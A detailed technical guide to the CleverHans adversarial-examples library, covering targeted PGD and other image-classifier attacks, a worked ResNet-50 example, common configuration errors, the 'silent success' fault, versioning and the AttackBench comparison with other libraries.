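CleverHans implements most of the attacks described so far as functions that take a classifier, a batch of images and a few settings, and return altered images. Version 4 works with PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 and JAX, which are software frameworks for building and training neural networks. It dropped support for TensorFlow 1, but CleverHans keeps the old code in a folder for version 3.1.0, and anyone repeating an older experiment will probably need it.

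CleverHans offers little example code for ImageNet. According to its README, the tutorials train small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attack them with FGSM and PGD. The folder for further examples is empty. The maintainers write in the README that a different dataset or model isn't enough reason to add a tutorial, because they would have to test every line of it indefinitely. Users therefore have to supply the pretrained network and target labels and prepare the images themselves.

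### Which attacks accept a target?

Version 4 has a separate folder of attacks for each framework. The maintainers give priority to PyTorch, which has the widest choice:

| Attack in version 4 | PyTorch | TensorFlow 2 | JAX | Accepts a target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Projected gradient descent | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
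| SPSA | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Momentum iterative method | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sparse L1 descent | yes | no | no | yes |
| HopSkipJump | yes | no | no | yes, with a starting image |
| Noise | yes | no | no | no |
| Semantic (inverts the colours) | yes | no | no | no |

CleverHans calls FGSM the "fast gradient method" because its version also handles the L1 and L2 norms. In TensorFlow 2, the library has separate functions for the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start, and the attack of Mądry and colleagues, which is PGD with one. PyTorch users choose between the two attacks by changing one argument.

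The TensorFlow 1 code has about twice as many attacks:

| Attack in version 3.1.0 | Accepts a target label |
|---|---|
| FastGradientMethod, BasicIterativeMethod, ProjectedGradientDescent, MadryEtAl, MomentumIterativeMethod | yes |
| CarliniWagnerL2, ElasticNetMethod | yes |
| SaliencyMapMethod, SPSA, SparseL1Descent | yes |
| LBFGS | always targeted |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | yes, with a starting image |
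| MaxConfidence | aims at each wrong label in turn, but any of them counts |
| FastFeatureAdversaries | no, it aims at the network's internal response to another image |
| DeepFool, SpatialTransformationMethod, VirtualAdversarialMethod, Noise, Semantic | no |

Several of the old defaults suit a dataset with ten classes better than one with 1,000. The documentation for this code, CleverHans' *attacks module*, lists a default of ten classes for MaxConfidence. With all 1,000 classes, the attack has to run 999 times per image, which takes about 40,000 gradients if each run has 40 steps. DeepFool is limited to the ten most probable labels unless the user raises the number.

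By default, the Carlini–Wagner attack in CleverHans tries 5 values of its constant c with up to 1,000 steps each. This gives at most 5,000 steps in total, a fortieth of the 200,000 gradients that Carlini and Wagner computed for each image when they compared loss functions. The attack also stops early by default if the loss stops falling. The elastic-net attack has this option switched off, and its documentation warns that stopping early "hurts performance, particularly on ImageNet". When measuring the smallest change needed to fool an ImageNet classifier, it makes sense to switch the option off for Carlini–Wagner too.

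### Two ways to specify the target

In version 3.1.0 every attack is a class. The user creates an attack object for one model and then calls its `generate` method:

```python
attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(model, sess=sess)
x_adv = attack.generate(x, y_target=one_hot_target,
                        eps=8/255, eps_iter=1/255, nb_iter=40,
                        clip_min=0.0, clip_max=1.0)
```

The user passes the target class as `y_target`, in one-hot form. For guacamole, this is a row of 1,000 numbers, with a 1 at position 924 (counting from zero) and 0 everywhere else. The model must be an instance of the library's `Model` class or a wrapper that records whether the network returns logits or probabilities.

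These lines only build a TensorFlow 1 graph, a description of the whole computation, which runs later in a session. The method `generate_np` builds the graph, runs it and returns an ordinary array. Building a graph takes time, so `generate_np` stores graphs and reuses them. The CleverHans source code shows that a PGD user can change ε, the step size, the labels or the valid pixel range without a new graph, but a different norm, loss or number of steps requires one.

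Version 4 replaces the class with a function that runs on the images immediately. The model can be any function that returns logits. The caller passes the label as an integer in `y`, such as 924 for guacamole, and sets `targeted=True` to make it the target. The PyTorch version of HopSkipJump still uses `y_target`, and it also needs an image that already has the target label.

The two interfaces treat incomplete instructions differently:

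| What the user supplies | Version 3.1.0 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A target, marked as one | moves towards it | moves towards it |
| A label in `y` and nothing else | moves away from it | moves away from it |
| No label | moves away from the model's own prediction | moves away from the model's own prediction |
| `targeted=True` but no label | not possible | moves towards the model's own prediction |
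| Both `y` and `y_target` | stops with an error | not possible |

In CleverHans version 4, a targeted attack needs both the target label, passed as `y`, and `targeted=True`, but omitting either one produces no error message. If a user attacking a picture of a cat passes 924 (guacamole) as `y` but forgets `targeted=True`, the attack raises the loss for guacamole, a label the model was already unlikely to give. The targeted success rate will be close to zero, and the classifier will seem very robust. If the user sets `targeted=True` but omits `y`, the attack lowers the loss for the label the model already gives, making the model more confident that the picture shows a cat.

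Leaving out the label gives a slightly faulty untargeted attack. A classifier with 76% accuracy mislabels 24% of the images before any attack. The code moves those images away from the classifier's wrong label, and they may land on the correct one. Comparing the results with the true labels then gives a robust accuracy that is too high. The library's *cifar10 tutorial* calls PGD without a label in both training and testing.

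The default uses the model's prediction to avoid label leaking, in which a network trained on one-step attacks built from the correct labels can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. For a test, the evaluator has the true labels and should pass in either those or a target.

The order of the arguments can also cause errors. In TensorFlow 2, PGD takes a loss function between the norm and the lower pixel limit, while the PyTorch function has no such argument and always uses cross-entropy. A call with only positional arguments can therefore be right in one framework and wrong in the other. In *CelverHans PGD model was not running*, a post on the TensorFlow forum, a user passed 40 right after an ε of 0.1. PGD treats the argument in that position as the step size, and the run stopped with an assertion error, probably because the code does not allow a step larger than ε. Writing `eps_iter=`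 and `nb_iter=` in the call avoids the problem.

### The PGD code, line by line

Without its error checks, and with shorter variable names, PGD in version 4 for PyTorch amounts to this:

```python
delta = torch.empty_like(x).uniform_(-eps, eps)              # 1
z = torch.clamp(x + clip_eta(delta, norm, eps), low, high)   # 2
if y is None:                                                # 3
    y = model(x).argmax(1)
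for step in range(nb_iter):                                  # 4
    z = fast_gradient_method(model, z, eps_iter, norm,
                             low, high, y, targeted)         # 5
    delta = clip_eta(z - x, norm, eps)                       # 6
    z = torch.clamp(x + delta, low, high)                    # 7
return z                                                     # 8
```

Here `x` is the original batch and `z` the altered one. Line 1 draws the random start, a separate number between −ε and ε for every colour value. The argument `rand_init=False` sets these numbers to zero, which gives the basic iterative method, and `rand_minmax` changes the range they are drawn from.

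Adapted copies of this code can differ from it in small ways that affect the attack. The French research institute IRT SystemX publishes one such copy in *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.projected_gradient_descent*. When the user leaves `rand_minmax` unset, a bug in that copy sets both ends of the random range to +ε. Every colour value then starts exactly ε higher than in the original image, so the "random" start is the same slightly brighter image each time, and restarting the attack achieves nothing.

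Line 2 moves the starting point into the permitted region and then into the valid pixel range. For an L∞ limit, the first step changes nothing because the draw in line 1 already lies between −ε and ε. For an L2 limit, however, the draw for a 224 by 224 pixel image has an L2 length of about 224ε, so `clip_eta` shrinks it by a factor of about 224, and the attack always starts on the surface of the permitted ball.

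If the user has not supplied a label, line 3 picks one from the unaltered image before the loop begins. If the code instead picked a new label at every step, an untargeted attack that had just succeeded would start moving away from the wrong label it had found.

Most of the work happens in line 5, which calls the one-step attack. The name `eps` has two meanings at this point, since PGD's step size becomes the one-step attack's ε. IRT SystemX's *Coverage for robustAI/advertrain/dependencies/cleverhans/fast_gradient\_method.py* (2025) contains an adapted copy of this function, and it proceeds as follows:

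1. It copies the current image and asks PyTorch to keep track of gradients for the copy.
2. It runs the network and computes the cross-entropy loss for `y`.
3. If `targeted` is true, it multiplies the loss by −1.
4. It backpropagates to get the gradient for each colour value.
5. It adds the step that raises the loss most, which for L∞ is the step size times the sign of the gradient.
6. It clips the result to the valid pixel range, if the user has given both ends of it.

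The function always increases its loss. The third item makes the attack targeted by negating the target's loss, so increasing the negated value lowers the loss itself. PyTorch averages the loss over the batch, so in a batch of 50 each image's gradient is a fiftieth of what it would be alone, but taking the sign of the gradient removes this difference.

Line 6 keeps each value within ε of the original `x`. Suppose ε is 8/255 and the random start moves a value from 100 to 105.3 on the 0-to-255 scale. If the next three steps each raise the value by 1, it goes to 106.3, 107.3 and 108.3, and line 6 reduces the last of these to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the value to 107. Line 7 clips the result to the valid pixel range.

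Line 7 repeats the one-step attack's clipping to the valid range because, according to a comment in the 3.1.0 code, subtracting the original image and adding it back can introduce a tiny numerical error.

A user reported on the library's GitHub page that calling `clip_eta` in a loop with an L2 limit used more and more memory until the graphics card ran out. The suggested fix replaces one line with a multiplication that creates a new array. PGD does not accept an L1 limit. The best single L1 step changes only one colour value, and the error message in version 3.1.0 lists SparseL1Descent as the alternative.

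The loop runs for the full number of steps, even if an image gets the target label at step 3. Line 8 returns the last image, although Pintor and colleagues found that an earlier one may be better. The function also has no argument for restarts, so a user who wants them has to call it several times and keep, for each image, any result that has the target label.

The 3.1.0 class performs the same operations in the same order but has two extra options. One lets the user replace cross-entropy with another loss function, such as a logit loss, which the PyTorch function in version 4 does not allow. The other ignores the gradient for colour values that are already at 0 or 1 and would only be clipped. This makes no difference under L∞, but under L2 it prevents the attack from using part of each step on values that cannot change.

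### A worked example

The code below attacks a ResNet-50 from torchvision, PyTorch's collection of pretrained image models. The attack uses a limit of 8/255, a step size of 1/255 and 40 steps.

```python
import numpy as np
import torch
from torchvision import transforms as T
from torchvision.models import resnet50, ResNet50_Weights
from cleverhans.torch.attacks.projected_gradient_descent import (
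    projected_gradient_descent)

prepare = T.Compose([T.Resize(256), T.CenterCrop(224), T.ToTensor()])

class PixelModel(torch.nn.Module):
    """Takes pixels from 0 to 1 and normalises them itself."""
    def __init__(self, net):
        super().__init__()
        self.net = net
        self.normalise = T.Normalize([0.485, 0.456, 0.406],
                                     [0.229, 0.224, 0.225])
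    def forward(self, x):
        return self.net(self.normalise(x))

net = resnet50(weights=ResNet50_Weights.IMAGENET1K_V1)
model = PixelModel(net).eval().requires_grad_(False)

# x: a batch of images loaded with `prepare`
# y_true: their correct labels, integers from 0 to 999
assert x.min() >= 0 and x.max() <= 1

torch.manual_seed(0)
offset = torch.randint(1, 1000, y_true.shape, device=y_true.device)
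target = (y_true + offset) % 1000

x_adv = projected_gradient_descent(
    model, x,
    eps=8/255, eps_iter=1/255, nb_iter=40, norm=np.inf,
    clip_min=0.0, clip_max=1.0,
    y=target, targeted=True, sanity_checks=False,
).detach()

x_saved = torch.round(x_adv * 255) / 255
with torch.no_grad():
    before = model(x).argmax(1)
    after = model(x_saved).argmax(1)

correct = before == y_true
success_rate = (after == target)[correct].float().mean()
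largest_change = (x_saved - x).abs().max() * 255
```

The arguments of the attack do the following:

| Argument | Value here | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | `PixelModel` | any function from images to logits |
| `x` | the batch | the original images, on the scale that ε refers to |
| `eps` | 8/255 | the largest change to any colour value |
| `eps_iter` | 1/255 | the change per step |
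| `nb_iter` | 40 | the number of steps |
| `norm` | `np.inf` | the measure of size: `np.inf` for L∞ or 2 for L2 |
| `clip_min`, `clip_max` | 0 and 1 | the valid pixel range |
| `y` | `target` | one integer label per image |
| `targeted` | `True` | whether to move towards `y` or away from it |
| `rand_init` | left at `True` | the random start |
| `rand_minmax` | left at ε | the width of the random start |
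| `sanity_checks` | `False` | the library's checks on the input range |

The `assert` line in the example replaces the library's built-in range checks. Those checks pass PyTorch arrays to NumPy, which cannot read them from a graphics card, so they can stop a valid run.

PyTorch computes gradients for the network's weights as well as for the image unless the code calls `requires_grad_(False)` on the network. The attack doesn't need the weight gradients, and leaving them in place would corrupt the next update if someone later trained the network. The images PGD returns also carry a record of how PyTorch computed them, which `.detach()` removes.

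The example picks each image's target at random from the 999 wrong labels, all equally likely. It draws an offset between 1 and 999, adds it to the correct label and takes the remainder after division by 1,000. With a correct label of 281 (tabby cat) and an offset of 643, the target is 924. An offset of 800 gives 1,081, which becomes 81. Drawing from all 1,000 labels would pick the correct one for an average of 50 of the 50,000 validation images, and an attack towards the correct label does not test robustness. The fixed seed makes the draw repeatable, so two networks can be attacked with the same targets if the images come in the same order.

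An ordinary image file stores colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but PGD returns fractions because of its random start. Steps of exactly 1/255 preserve each value's starting fraction until the value hits a limit. Rounding the output then moves each value by up to half a step. With `rand_init=False` and the same step size, every value stays a whole number, so rounding changes nothing.

Rounding cannot push the change past the limit in this example, because the original pixel values and the limit of 8 are whole numbers. The original values are whole because `prepare` resizes the picture before converting it to a PyTorch array. Resizing afterwards would give fractional values, and rounding could then add up to half a step to the largest change.

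Images are usually converted to 8 bits with a plain integer cast, which drops the fraction instead of rounding. A value that should be 92 but is computed as 91.99999 becomes 91, one step outside the limit. Saving the images as PNG preserves every value, while JPEG compression changes the values and can undo the attack.

The success rate counts only images that the network labels correctly before the attack and assigns the target label after rounding. The share that lost the correct label is a separate figure and is also worth recording. `largest_change` should be 8, apart from a very small floating-point error.

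Two checks show whether the set-up works. The average of `correct` over the whole validation set should be about 76% for this network. If it is close to 0.1%, the labels are probably in a different order from the network's outputs. The targeted success rate should be close to 100%, since Su and colleagues reached nearly that rate on 18 undefended classifiers with only ten steps. A much lower rate on an undefended network usually means a setting is wrong.

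### Mistakes that change the attack

Most pretrained PyTorch networks expect normalised images, with an average subtracted from each colour channel and the result divided by a standard deviation. The preparation code that torchvision supplies with its weights includes this step. If a user applies it first and then attacks the normalised images with `eps=8/255`, the limit refers to the wrong units. One normalised unit of red is 0.229 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the real limit is

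8/255 × 0.229 ≈ 1.8/255

The limits for green and blue are almost the same. The attack has less than a quarter of the intended range. On an undefended network it will probably succeed anyway, because Carlini and Wagner needed only about 1.5 steps on average to reach a random target on Inception v3. The mistake then goes unnoticed, and when someone uses the same code to test a defence, the defence looks much stronger than it is.

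The valid range changes too. In the red channel it runs from −2.118 (black) to 2.249 (white), and the other two channels have different limits. *fgs.py*, a short attack script for pretrained PyTorch networks, works in normalised units and clips each channel to its own range. Version 4 of CleverHans accepts only one lower and one upper limit for all channels. Setting these to the widest range, −2.118 to 2.64, lets red values rise to 278 on a scale that ends at 255. Leaving them at 0 and 1 is worse, because it clips all red values to between 124 and 182. Normalising inside the model, as `PixelModel` does, avoids all of these problems.

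The *cifar10 tutorial* scales pixel values to between −1 and 1, so its ε of 0.05 is equivalent to about 6.4/255 on a 0 to 1 scale. Copying 0.05 into code that uses the 0 to 1 scale doubles the perturbation limit to 12.75/255. The tutorial also doesn't restrict pixel values to the valid range, so its attack images can contain values below black and above white.

The default PGD settings in CleverHans 3.1.0 are unsuitable for ImageNet. They use ε = 0.3, a step size of 0.05 and ten steps. If pixels range from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.3 is about 76/255, more than nine times the usual ImageNet limit of 8/255. This ε is common for MNIST, whose images are mostly pure black or white, but a change of that size is obvious in a photograph. A defence that fails under it may still hold at 8/255. If pixels range from 0 to 255, 0.3 is less than a third of the gap between adjacent pixel values, so rounding to whole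 numbers would restore the original image.

Changing only ε is not enough either. With `eps=8/255` and the default step of 0.05, the code stops with an error because the step is larger than ε. With `eps=16/255` it runs, but each step is about 80% of ε. Version 4 has no defaults for ε, the step size or the number of steps, so the user has to choose them. Version 2.1.0 of CleverHans' *attacks module* also described all three as required.

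An attack can also take too few steps to cover the allowed region. With ε = 8/255 and a step size of 1/255, five steps from the original image can change a pixel value by at most 5/255. A random start can increase the distance to the limit, since a value that starts at an offset of −8/255 needs 16 steps to reach +8/255. Ten steps are enough only for the 62.5% of values that start at −2/255 or higher. Forty steps are enough to cross the region twice, with eight left over.

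Two other libraries are Torchattacks, a collection of attacks for PyTorch, and ARES, a research toolkit whose basic iterative method starts from the original image. The table gives all distances in steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Settings | ε | Step size | Number of steps | Longest possible path | Full width of the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans 3.1.0, default PGD | 76.5 | 12.75 | 10 | 127.5 | 153 |
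| *cifar10 tutorial* | 6.4 | 1.3 | 40 | 51 | 12.8 |
| Torchattacks, default PGD | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 16 |
| ARES, default basic iterative method | 4 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Worked example | 8 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 16 |

The old CleverHans defaults are the only ones whose steps cannot add up to the full width of the allowed region. Even that total is a minimum, because real paths double back whenever a gradient changes sign. In *How Many Dimensions*, Godfrey (2023) calculates the step size from ε and the number of steps, then doubles it because a step that is too small is the greater worry. By that reasoning, an evaluator limited to ten steps at ε = 8/255 should use a step of about 2/255, as Torchattacks does.

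The attack also weakens if the model returns probabilities instead of logits, because the loss function in version 4 then applies softmax a second time. With 1,000 classes, the loss can then only vary between about 6.9 and 5.9, however certain the network is. The gradient can shrink even more. If the target starts with a probability of one in a million, the slope of the loss for its logit is normally close to −1, but the extra softmax reduces it to about a millionth of that. The first steps then do little to raise the target's probability. If the network ends in a softmax layer, the user has to remove that layer before the attack. In version 3.1.0, the user has to set the model wrapper correctly for the kind of output the network gives.

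Forgetting `.eval()` affects networks such as ResNet-50 that use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. In training mode, the network calculates the scale from the current batch, so an image's label depends on the other images in the batch. The network also updates its stored averages on every pass, even if nobody changes the weights. At PyTorch's default rate, each pass keeps 90% of the old average, so only about 1.5% of the original is left after 40 steps. The attack has then altered the classifier as well as the images, and a later test of `model(x)` no longer measures the network the user downloaded.

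Small differences like these are why CleverHans's README asks people who publish results to name the released version, the attack and every setting that affects it. Its sample sentence gives "a max-norm `eps` of 0.3" without the pixel scale, so a reader cannot tell how large the change was. A full description of the worked example would state that it used targeted PGD from CleverHans 4.0.0 for PyTorch, with cross-entropy loss, an L∞ limit of 8/255 on pixels from 0 to 1, a step size of 1/255, 40 steps and one random start. It would also state that targets were drawn uniformly from the 999 wrong labels, and that success was counted after rounding to 8 bits, on images that the network labelled correctly before the attack.

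## How reliable is CleverHans as a reference implementation?

A classifier that keeps 60% accuracy under attack may be robust, or the attack may be badly written. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* gives this ambiguity as the reason for a reference implementation. When every laboratory writes its own PGD attack, the one with the weakest code may well publish the highest score. With the same code, settings and images, any difference in scores has to come from the classifiers.

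The developers also promise that, with CleverHans, "a high accuracy on a benchmark corresponds to a robust model". That doesn't follow, because sharing an attack makes results easier to compare but does not make the attack strong. If the attack fails against some kind of defence, everyone who runs it will overestimate that defence's robustness in the same way.

Comparing defences with the same attack can also mislead, because an attack may work well against one defence and poorly against another. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with two loss functions, cross-entropy and a loss built from differences between logits, on small classifiers with published defences. Against defensive distillation, which makes a network's probabilities so extreme that the gradient vanishes, cross-entropy left 99% of images correctly classified and the logit loss left none. Against a defence that tries to detect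 attacks, cross-entropy left 3% and the logit loss 68%. A laboratory that used only cross-entropy would therefore have ranked distillation far above the detector, and one that used only the logit loss would have reversed the ranking. Better attacks left about 1% of images correctly classified under each defence.

### Version numbers and benchmark results

CleverHans's developers use version numbers to show which results are comparable. Under semantic versioning, a common convention, the first of the three numbers (the major version) goes up when a change would break other people's programs. The developers also raise it when a bug fix changes any benchmark result, even if every program still runs. They reason that people rely on the library to turn the description of an experiment into a number, so changing that number is also a breaking change. They advise researchers to compare only results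 produced with the same major version.

There have been eight releases, which CleverHans' *Releases* lists with their main changes:

| Version | Main changes | Effect on earlier results, according to the notes |
|---|---|---|
| First release | FGSM, adversarial training and an MNIST tutorial | |
| 1.0.0 | saliency-map attack | two fixes that affect benchmarks |
| 2.0.0 | Carlini–Wagner attack, a common interface for all attacks, files for the NIPS 2017 contest | none mentioned |
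| 2.1.0 | SPSA, more options for the elastic-net attack | none mentioned |
| 3.0.0 | many stronger attacks, partial PyTorch support | not comparable with version 2 |
| 3.0.1 | fixes to PGD and SPSA | none mentioned |
| 3.1.0 | last version for TensorFlow 1, with trial versions of the newer code | none mentioned |
| 4.0.0 | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 and JAX only | none mentioned |

The first release came out in September 2016, and the developers had to apply their rule only two months later. Version 1.0.0 fixed a fault in the function that computes the loss, which had weakened both attacks and training, and another in the function that measures accuracy, which could make the figure too high. Both faults inflated the score of a classifier that already existed. The overall effect is harder to guess for a network both trained and tested with the first release, since worse training could have lowered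 its accuracy.

In the notes for version 3.0.0, the developers warn users not to compare its results with those from version 2, because many attacks had become stronger. They list some changes that could have had this effect, such as more consistent handling of logits and probabilities, but they don't say how much stronger any attack became, so nobody can correct an old figure. If one paper reports 50% accuracy under version 2 and another reports 45% under version 3, the second defence may still be better, and the only way to find out is to rerun the test.

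The CleverHans developers recommend using the latest version for new results, and the version used in an earlier paper when comparing with that paper. Using the old version makes the comparison fair, but it may overstate how well both defences withstand attack. To get a fair comparison with a strong attack, an evaluator has to rerun the earlier defence under the new version, which is possible only if the model, or enough detail to rebuild it, has been published.

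The developers' rule allows a release with only the last version number changed if all benchmark results stay the same, but they may not have followed it every time. Version 3.0.1 came out six days after 3.0.0 and fixed a bug in PGD's `eps` argument, which sets the perturbation limit. The release notes give no details. The bug could easily have changed benchmark results, though it may only have caused an error message. Anyone who relies on a PGD result from 3.0.0 should rerun it.

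The CleverHans release notes for version 4.0.0 leave a similar gap. The developers had written that the notes for each release would make clear whether a new major version invalidated earlier results, but these cover only the supported frameworks and the location of the old code. It is safest to assume that results from versions 3 and 4 are not comparable, especially since the new code lacks some of the old options.

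### Who maintains it now?

Goodfellow and Papernot maintained CleverHans in its early years and together made about half of its 2,476 commits, or recorded changes to the code. The CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto has since taken over, with Jonas Guan as the contact. Snyk, a company that checks software packages for security problems, dates version 4.0.0 to 24 July 2021 on its *cleverhans* page.

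Work on the library has since nearly stopped. When Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, last updated its record of CleverHans in 2025, it counted no commits in the previous year, 45 open issues and one new pull request. The README still describes the library as being under continual development, but the software versions it lists for testing are years old (Python 3.6, PyTorch 1.7, TensorFlow 2.4 and JAX 0.2). The newest conversation shown on the developers' old mailing list, *cleverhans dev* on Google Groups, is from August 2019, but this is weak evidence because the README now directs people to a discussion board instead.

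People still use it. The same Ecosyste.ms record shows about 1,700 downloads a month and 134 other code repositories that depend on the package.

The long pause in releases has one benefit for a reference implementation. Two researchers who installed version 4.0.0 three years apart have the same attack code, which makes their results easier to compare. The README also explains how to install the newest unreleased code, which may differ from 4.0.0, so anyone who does this should record the exact commit. But the pause also leaves known faults unfixed, and version 4.0.0 lacks newer attacks such as Auto-PGD, so researchers who want them have to look elsewhere.

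### PGD returns the last image, even if an earlier one worked

One remaining fault is in PGD, the attack people use most. It returns the image from its last step even if the classifier assigned the target label only to an earlier one, and the evaluator then counts the attack as a failure.

Pintor and colleagues call this a "silent success", and they were the first to describe it as a general problem. They found it in all three frameworks of CleverHans 4.0.0, and in ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. These were the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks. An evaluator who checked a CleverHans result with any of the other three would have had the same fault in both tests.

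Pintor and colleagues counted the images where the attack's final version failed but an earlier one had succeeded. In a test with 100 images, this happened on 23 of them against k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and makes the loss very jagged. The original attack had left accuracy at 67%, and returning the earlier images would by itself have lowered that to about 44%. Pintor and colleagues did not test this fix separately, but combined it with taking more steps and averaging the gradient over 2,000 noisy copies of the image. Together, these changes brought accuracy down to 9%.

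Silent successes occurred on 33% of images against a defence that randomly transforms each image before classifying it, about as many as the 32% that still had their correct label at the end. Some of these successes may have been luck, because a randomised classifier can mislabel an image once and label it correctly the next time. The full set of fixes reduced this defence's accuracy to zero.

Silent successes did not occur on an undefended network or an adversarially trained one. On these networks, the loss falls smoothly, so the last image is usually the best or close to it. The fault therefore does the most harm when a defence makes the loss jagged, making that defence look better than it is.

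All these figures come from untargeted tests on small images with another library, SecML, so they do not measure how many successes CleverHans loses in a targeted attack on ImageNet. The fault could well affect targeted attacks more, because they lose a success if the image moves to any of the 999 labels other than the target, whereas untargeted attacks lose one only if the image returns to the correct label.

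Version 4.0.0 was still the latest CleverHans release in 2025, so a standard install included the PGD code that returns the last image. The older TensorFlow 1 version of PGD that CleverHans documents has the same design. Its loop passes only the step number and the current image to the next step, so it keeps no record of earlier images. A new CleverHans release would not fix adapted copies, such as the PGD that IRT SystemX publishes, which also returns the last image.

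The repair would change benchmark results, so it would require a version 5 under the versioning rule. Pintor and colleagues want researchers to retest all defences evaluated with the faulty implementations once those implementations are fixed.

Users don't have to wait for this. Pintor and colleagues suggest wrapping the attack in a function that remembers the best image. In CleverHans, it is easier to wrap the model, because PGD passes every image through it anyway. The code below continues the worked example from the previous section:

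```python
class KeepBest(torch.nn.Module):
    """Remembers the version of each image on which the target leads most."""
    def __init__(self, net, target):
        super().__init__()
        self.net, self.target = net, target
        self.best = None
    def forward(self, x):
        z = self.net(x)
        with torch.no_grad():
            t = self.target[:, None]
            rivals = z.scatter(1, t, float("-inf"))
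            lead = z.gather(1, t)[:, 0] - rivals.max(1).values
            if self.best is None:
                self.best, self.lead = x.detach().clone(), lead
            else:
                better = lead > self.lead
                self.best[better] = x.detach()[better]
                self.lead[better] = lead[better]
        return z

keeper = KeepBest(model, target)
last = projected_gradient_descent(
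    keeper, x, eps=8/255, eps_iter=1/255, nb_iter=40, norm=np.inf,
    clip_min=0.0, clip_max=1.0, y=target, targeted=True,
    sanity_checks=False)
with torch.no_grad():
    keeper(last)
x_adv = keeper.best
```

The lead is the target's logit minus the highest rival logit, so it is positive whenever the classifier gives the target label. The wrapper keeps the image with the largest lead instead of the first success, because a larger lead is more likely to stay positive after rounding to 8 bits. The extra call at the end is needed because PGD never passes its last image through the model. Running PGD again with the same `keeper`, images and targets adds a restart. If the defence is random, the evaluator should classify `x_adv` several times, since the largest lead may have been due to chance.

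### How does CleverHans compare with other libraries?

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of published attacks from six libraries and from the inventors' own code. They used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with five classifiers and 5,000 ImageNet images with four. They report 815 experiments, but the 510 they list for CIFAR-10 and the 140 for ImageNet add up to 650.

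Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. AttackBench wraps the classifier and counts the passes. When an attack reaches 2,000, the wrapper returns a correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish running but makes no more progress. For attacks with a fixed limit ε, such as PGD, AttackBench repeats the attack with different values of ε to find the smallest one that works. All the attacks were untargeted.

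The score, which Cinà and colleagues call optimality, compares each implementation with the best result that any of them achieved. They take the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image and treat these changes as the work of one ideal attack. They then plot accuracy against ε, both for the ideal attack and for the one they are scoring. If A* and A are the areas under these two curves, ρ is the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the limit at which the ideal attack brings accuracy to zero, then

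optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Suppose there are three images, and the classifier labels them all correctly. The smallest changes that any attack found are 2, 4 and 6 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, so ε₀ is 6. With ρ = 1, the area under a curve is the average change, counting failures as 6, so A* is 4. An attack that needs 2 steps for the first image and 5 for the second, and fails on the third, has an area of (2 + 5 + 6)/3, or about 4.33. Its optimality is (6 − 4.33)/(6 − 4), or about 83%. An attack that never succeeds should score 0.

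The results support the argument for a reference implementation. On CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm, the inventors' version of Auto-PGD averaged 91%, while the version in ART averaged 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of starting the attack from five random points instead of one, which uses up its passes before it can try smaller limits. The inventors' version is not always the best, however. On ImageNet under L∞, it scored 39%, compared with 97% for the version in the AdvLib library, which uses a different loss by default. Two papers that both report using "Auto-PGD" may therefore have run attacks of very different strength.

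It is harder to say whether CleverHans should be the reference, because AttackBench tested so little of it. The published scores for CleverHans cover only FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack on CIFAR-10, leaving out PGD and ImageNet. A PGD score would not have shown the last-image fault anyway, because the wrapper keeps the best image each attack finds.

FGSM did badly in every library. Under L∞ it averaged 62.9% in CleverHans and in each of the four other libraries that include it, compared with more than 97% for the best attacks. Under L2 it averaged about 38% in all four libraries tested. The low scores come from the method, which CleverHans implements as well as the other libraries do. But the developers also use FGSM in their example sentences for reporting a result. The technical report's example gives an accuracy of 97.9% under FGSM, and the current README's gives 71.3%. Such accuracies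 are weak evidence of robustness, even if the code is perfect.

The Carlini–Wagner attack allows a real comparison between libraries. The table gives the optimality of each version on the five classifiers, with averages calculated from these scores:

| Library | Undefended | Certified defence | k-winners-take-all | Adversarial training for unseen attacks | Adversarial training with extra data | Average |
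|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0% | 58.2% | 79.0% | 81.3% | 94.4% | 81.8% |
| Foolbox | 95.8% | 58.3% | 67.3% | 77.0% | 94.4% | 78.6% |
| CleverHans | 95.5% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 95.2% | 95.5% | 78.3% |
| ART | 84.8% | 46.6% | 58.0% | 88.6% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Torchattacks | 65.3% | 60.3% | 69.3% | 44.8% | 84.4% | 64.8% |

On average, CleverHans performs as well as Foolbox and slightly worse than AdvLib. Its version is the best of the five on the two adversarially trained networks and the worst on the certified defence, a network trained so that a program can prove some of its robustness.

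The problem is more serious for k-winners-take-all than the average suggests. The Carlini–Wagner attack doesn't limit how much it changes an image, so it should always succeed eventually, even if it has to turn the image into a different picture. The network mislabelled 99.3% of images under Foolbox's version of the attack but only 59.8% under CleverHans's, and it mislabels about 35% without any attack. Someone who tested this defence with CleverHans alone might have concluded that it stays about 40% accurate however much the image changes.

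That result may come from the settings more than the code. AttackBench used each library's default settings, except that it shortened the Carlini–Wagner attack to fit the 2,000 passes. A careful user would have noticed the failures and tried other settings. Cinà and colleagues did find a cause in ART's code, which computes the gradients of two logits separately and so needs an extra backward pass at every step.

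Some of the optimality scores also look wrong. Torchattacks' version of Auto-PGD scores 66% on the undefended network, although it made one forward pass and no backward passes, and succeeded on only 5.2% of images. Those must be images the network already got wrong, so by the definition above the score should be zero. Similar entries appear for other classifiers. The scores of attacks that succeeded on nearly every image are probably sound, but the scores of attacks with low success rates, including CleverHans's 61.2% against k-winners-take-all, need more caution.

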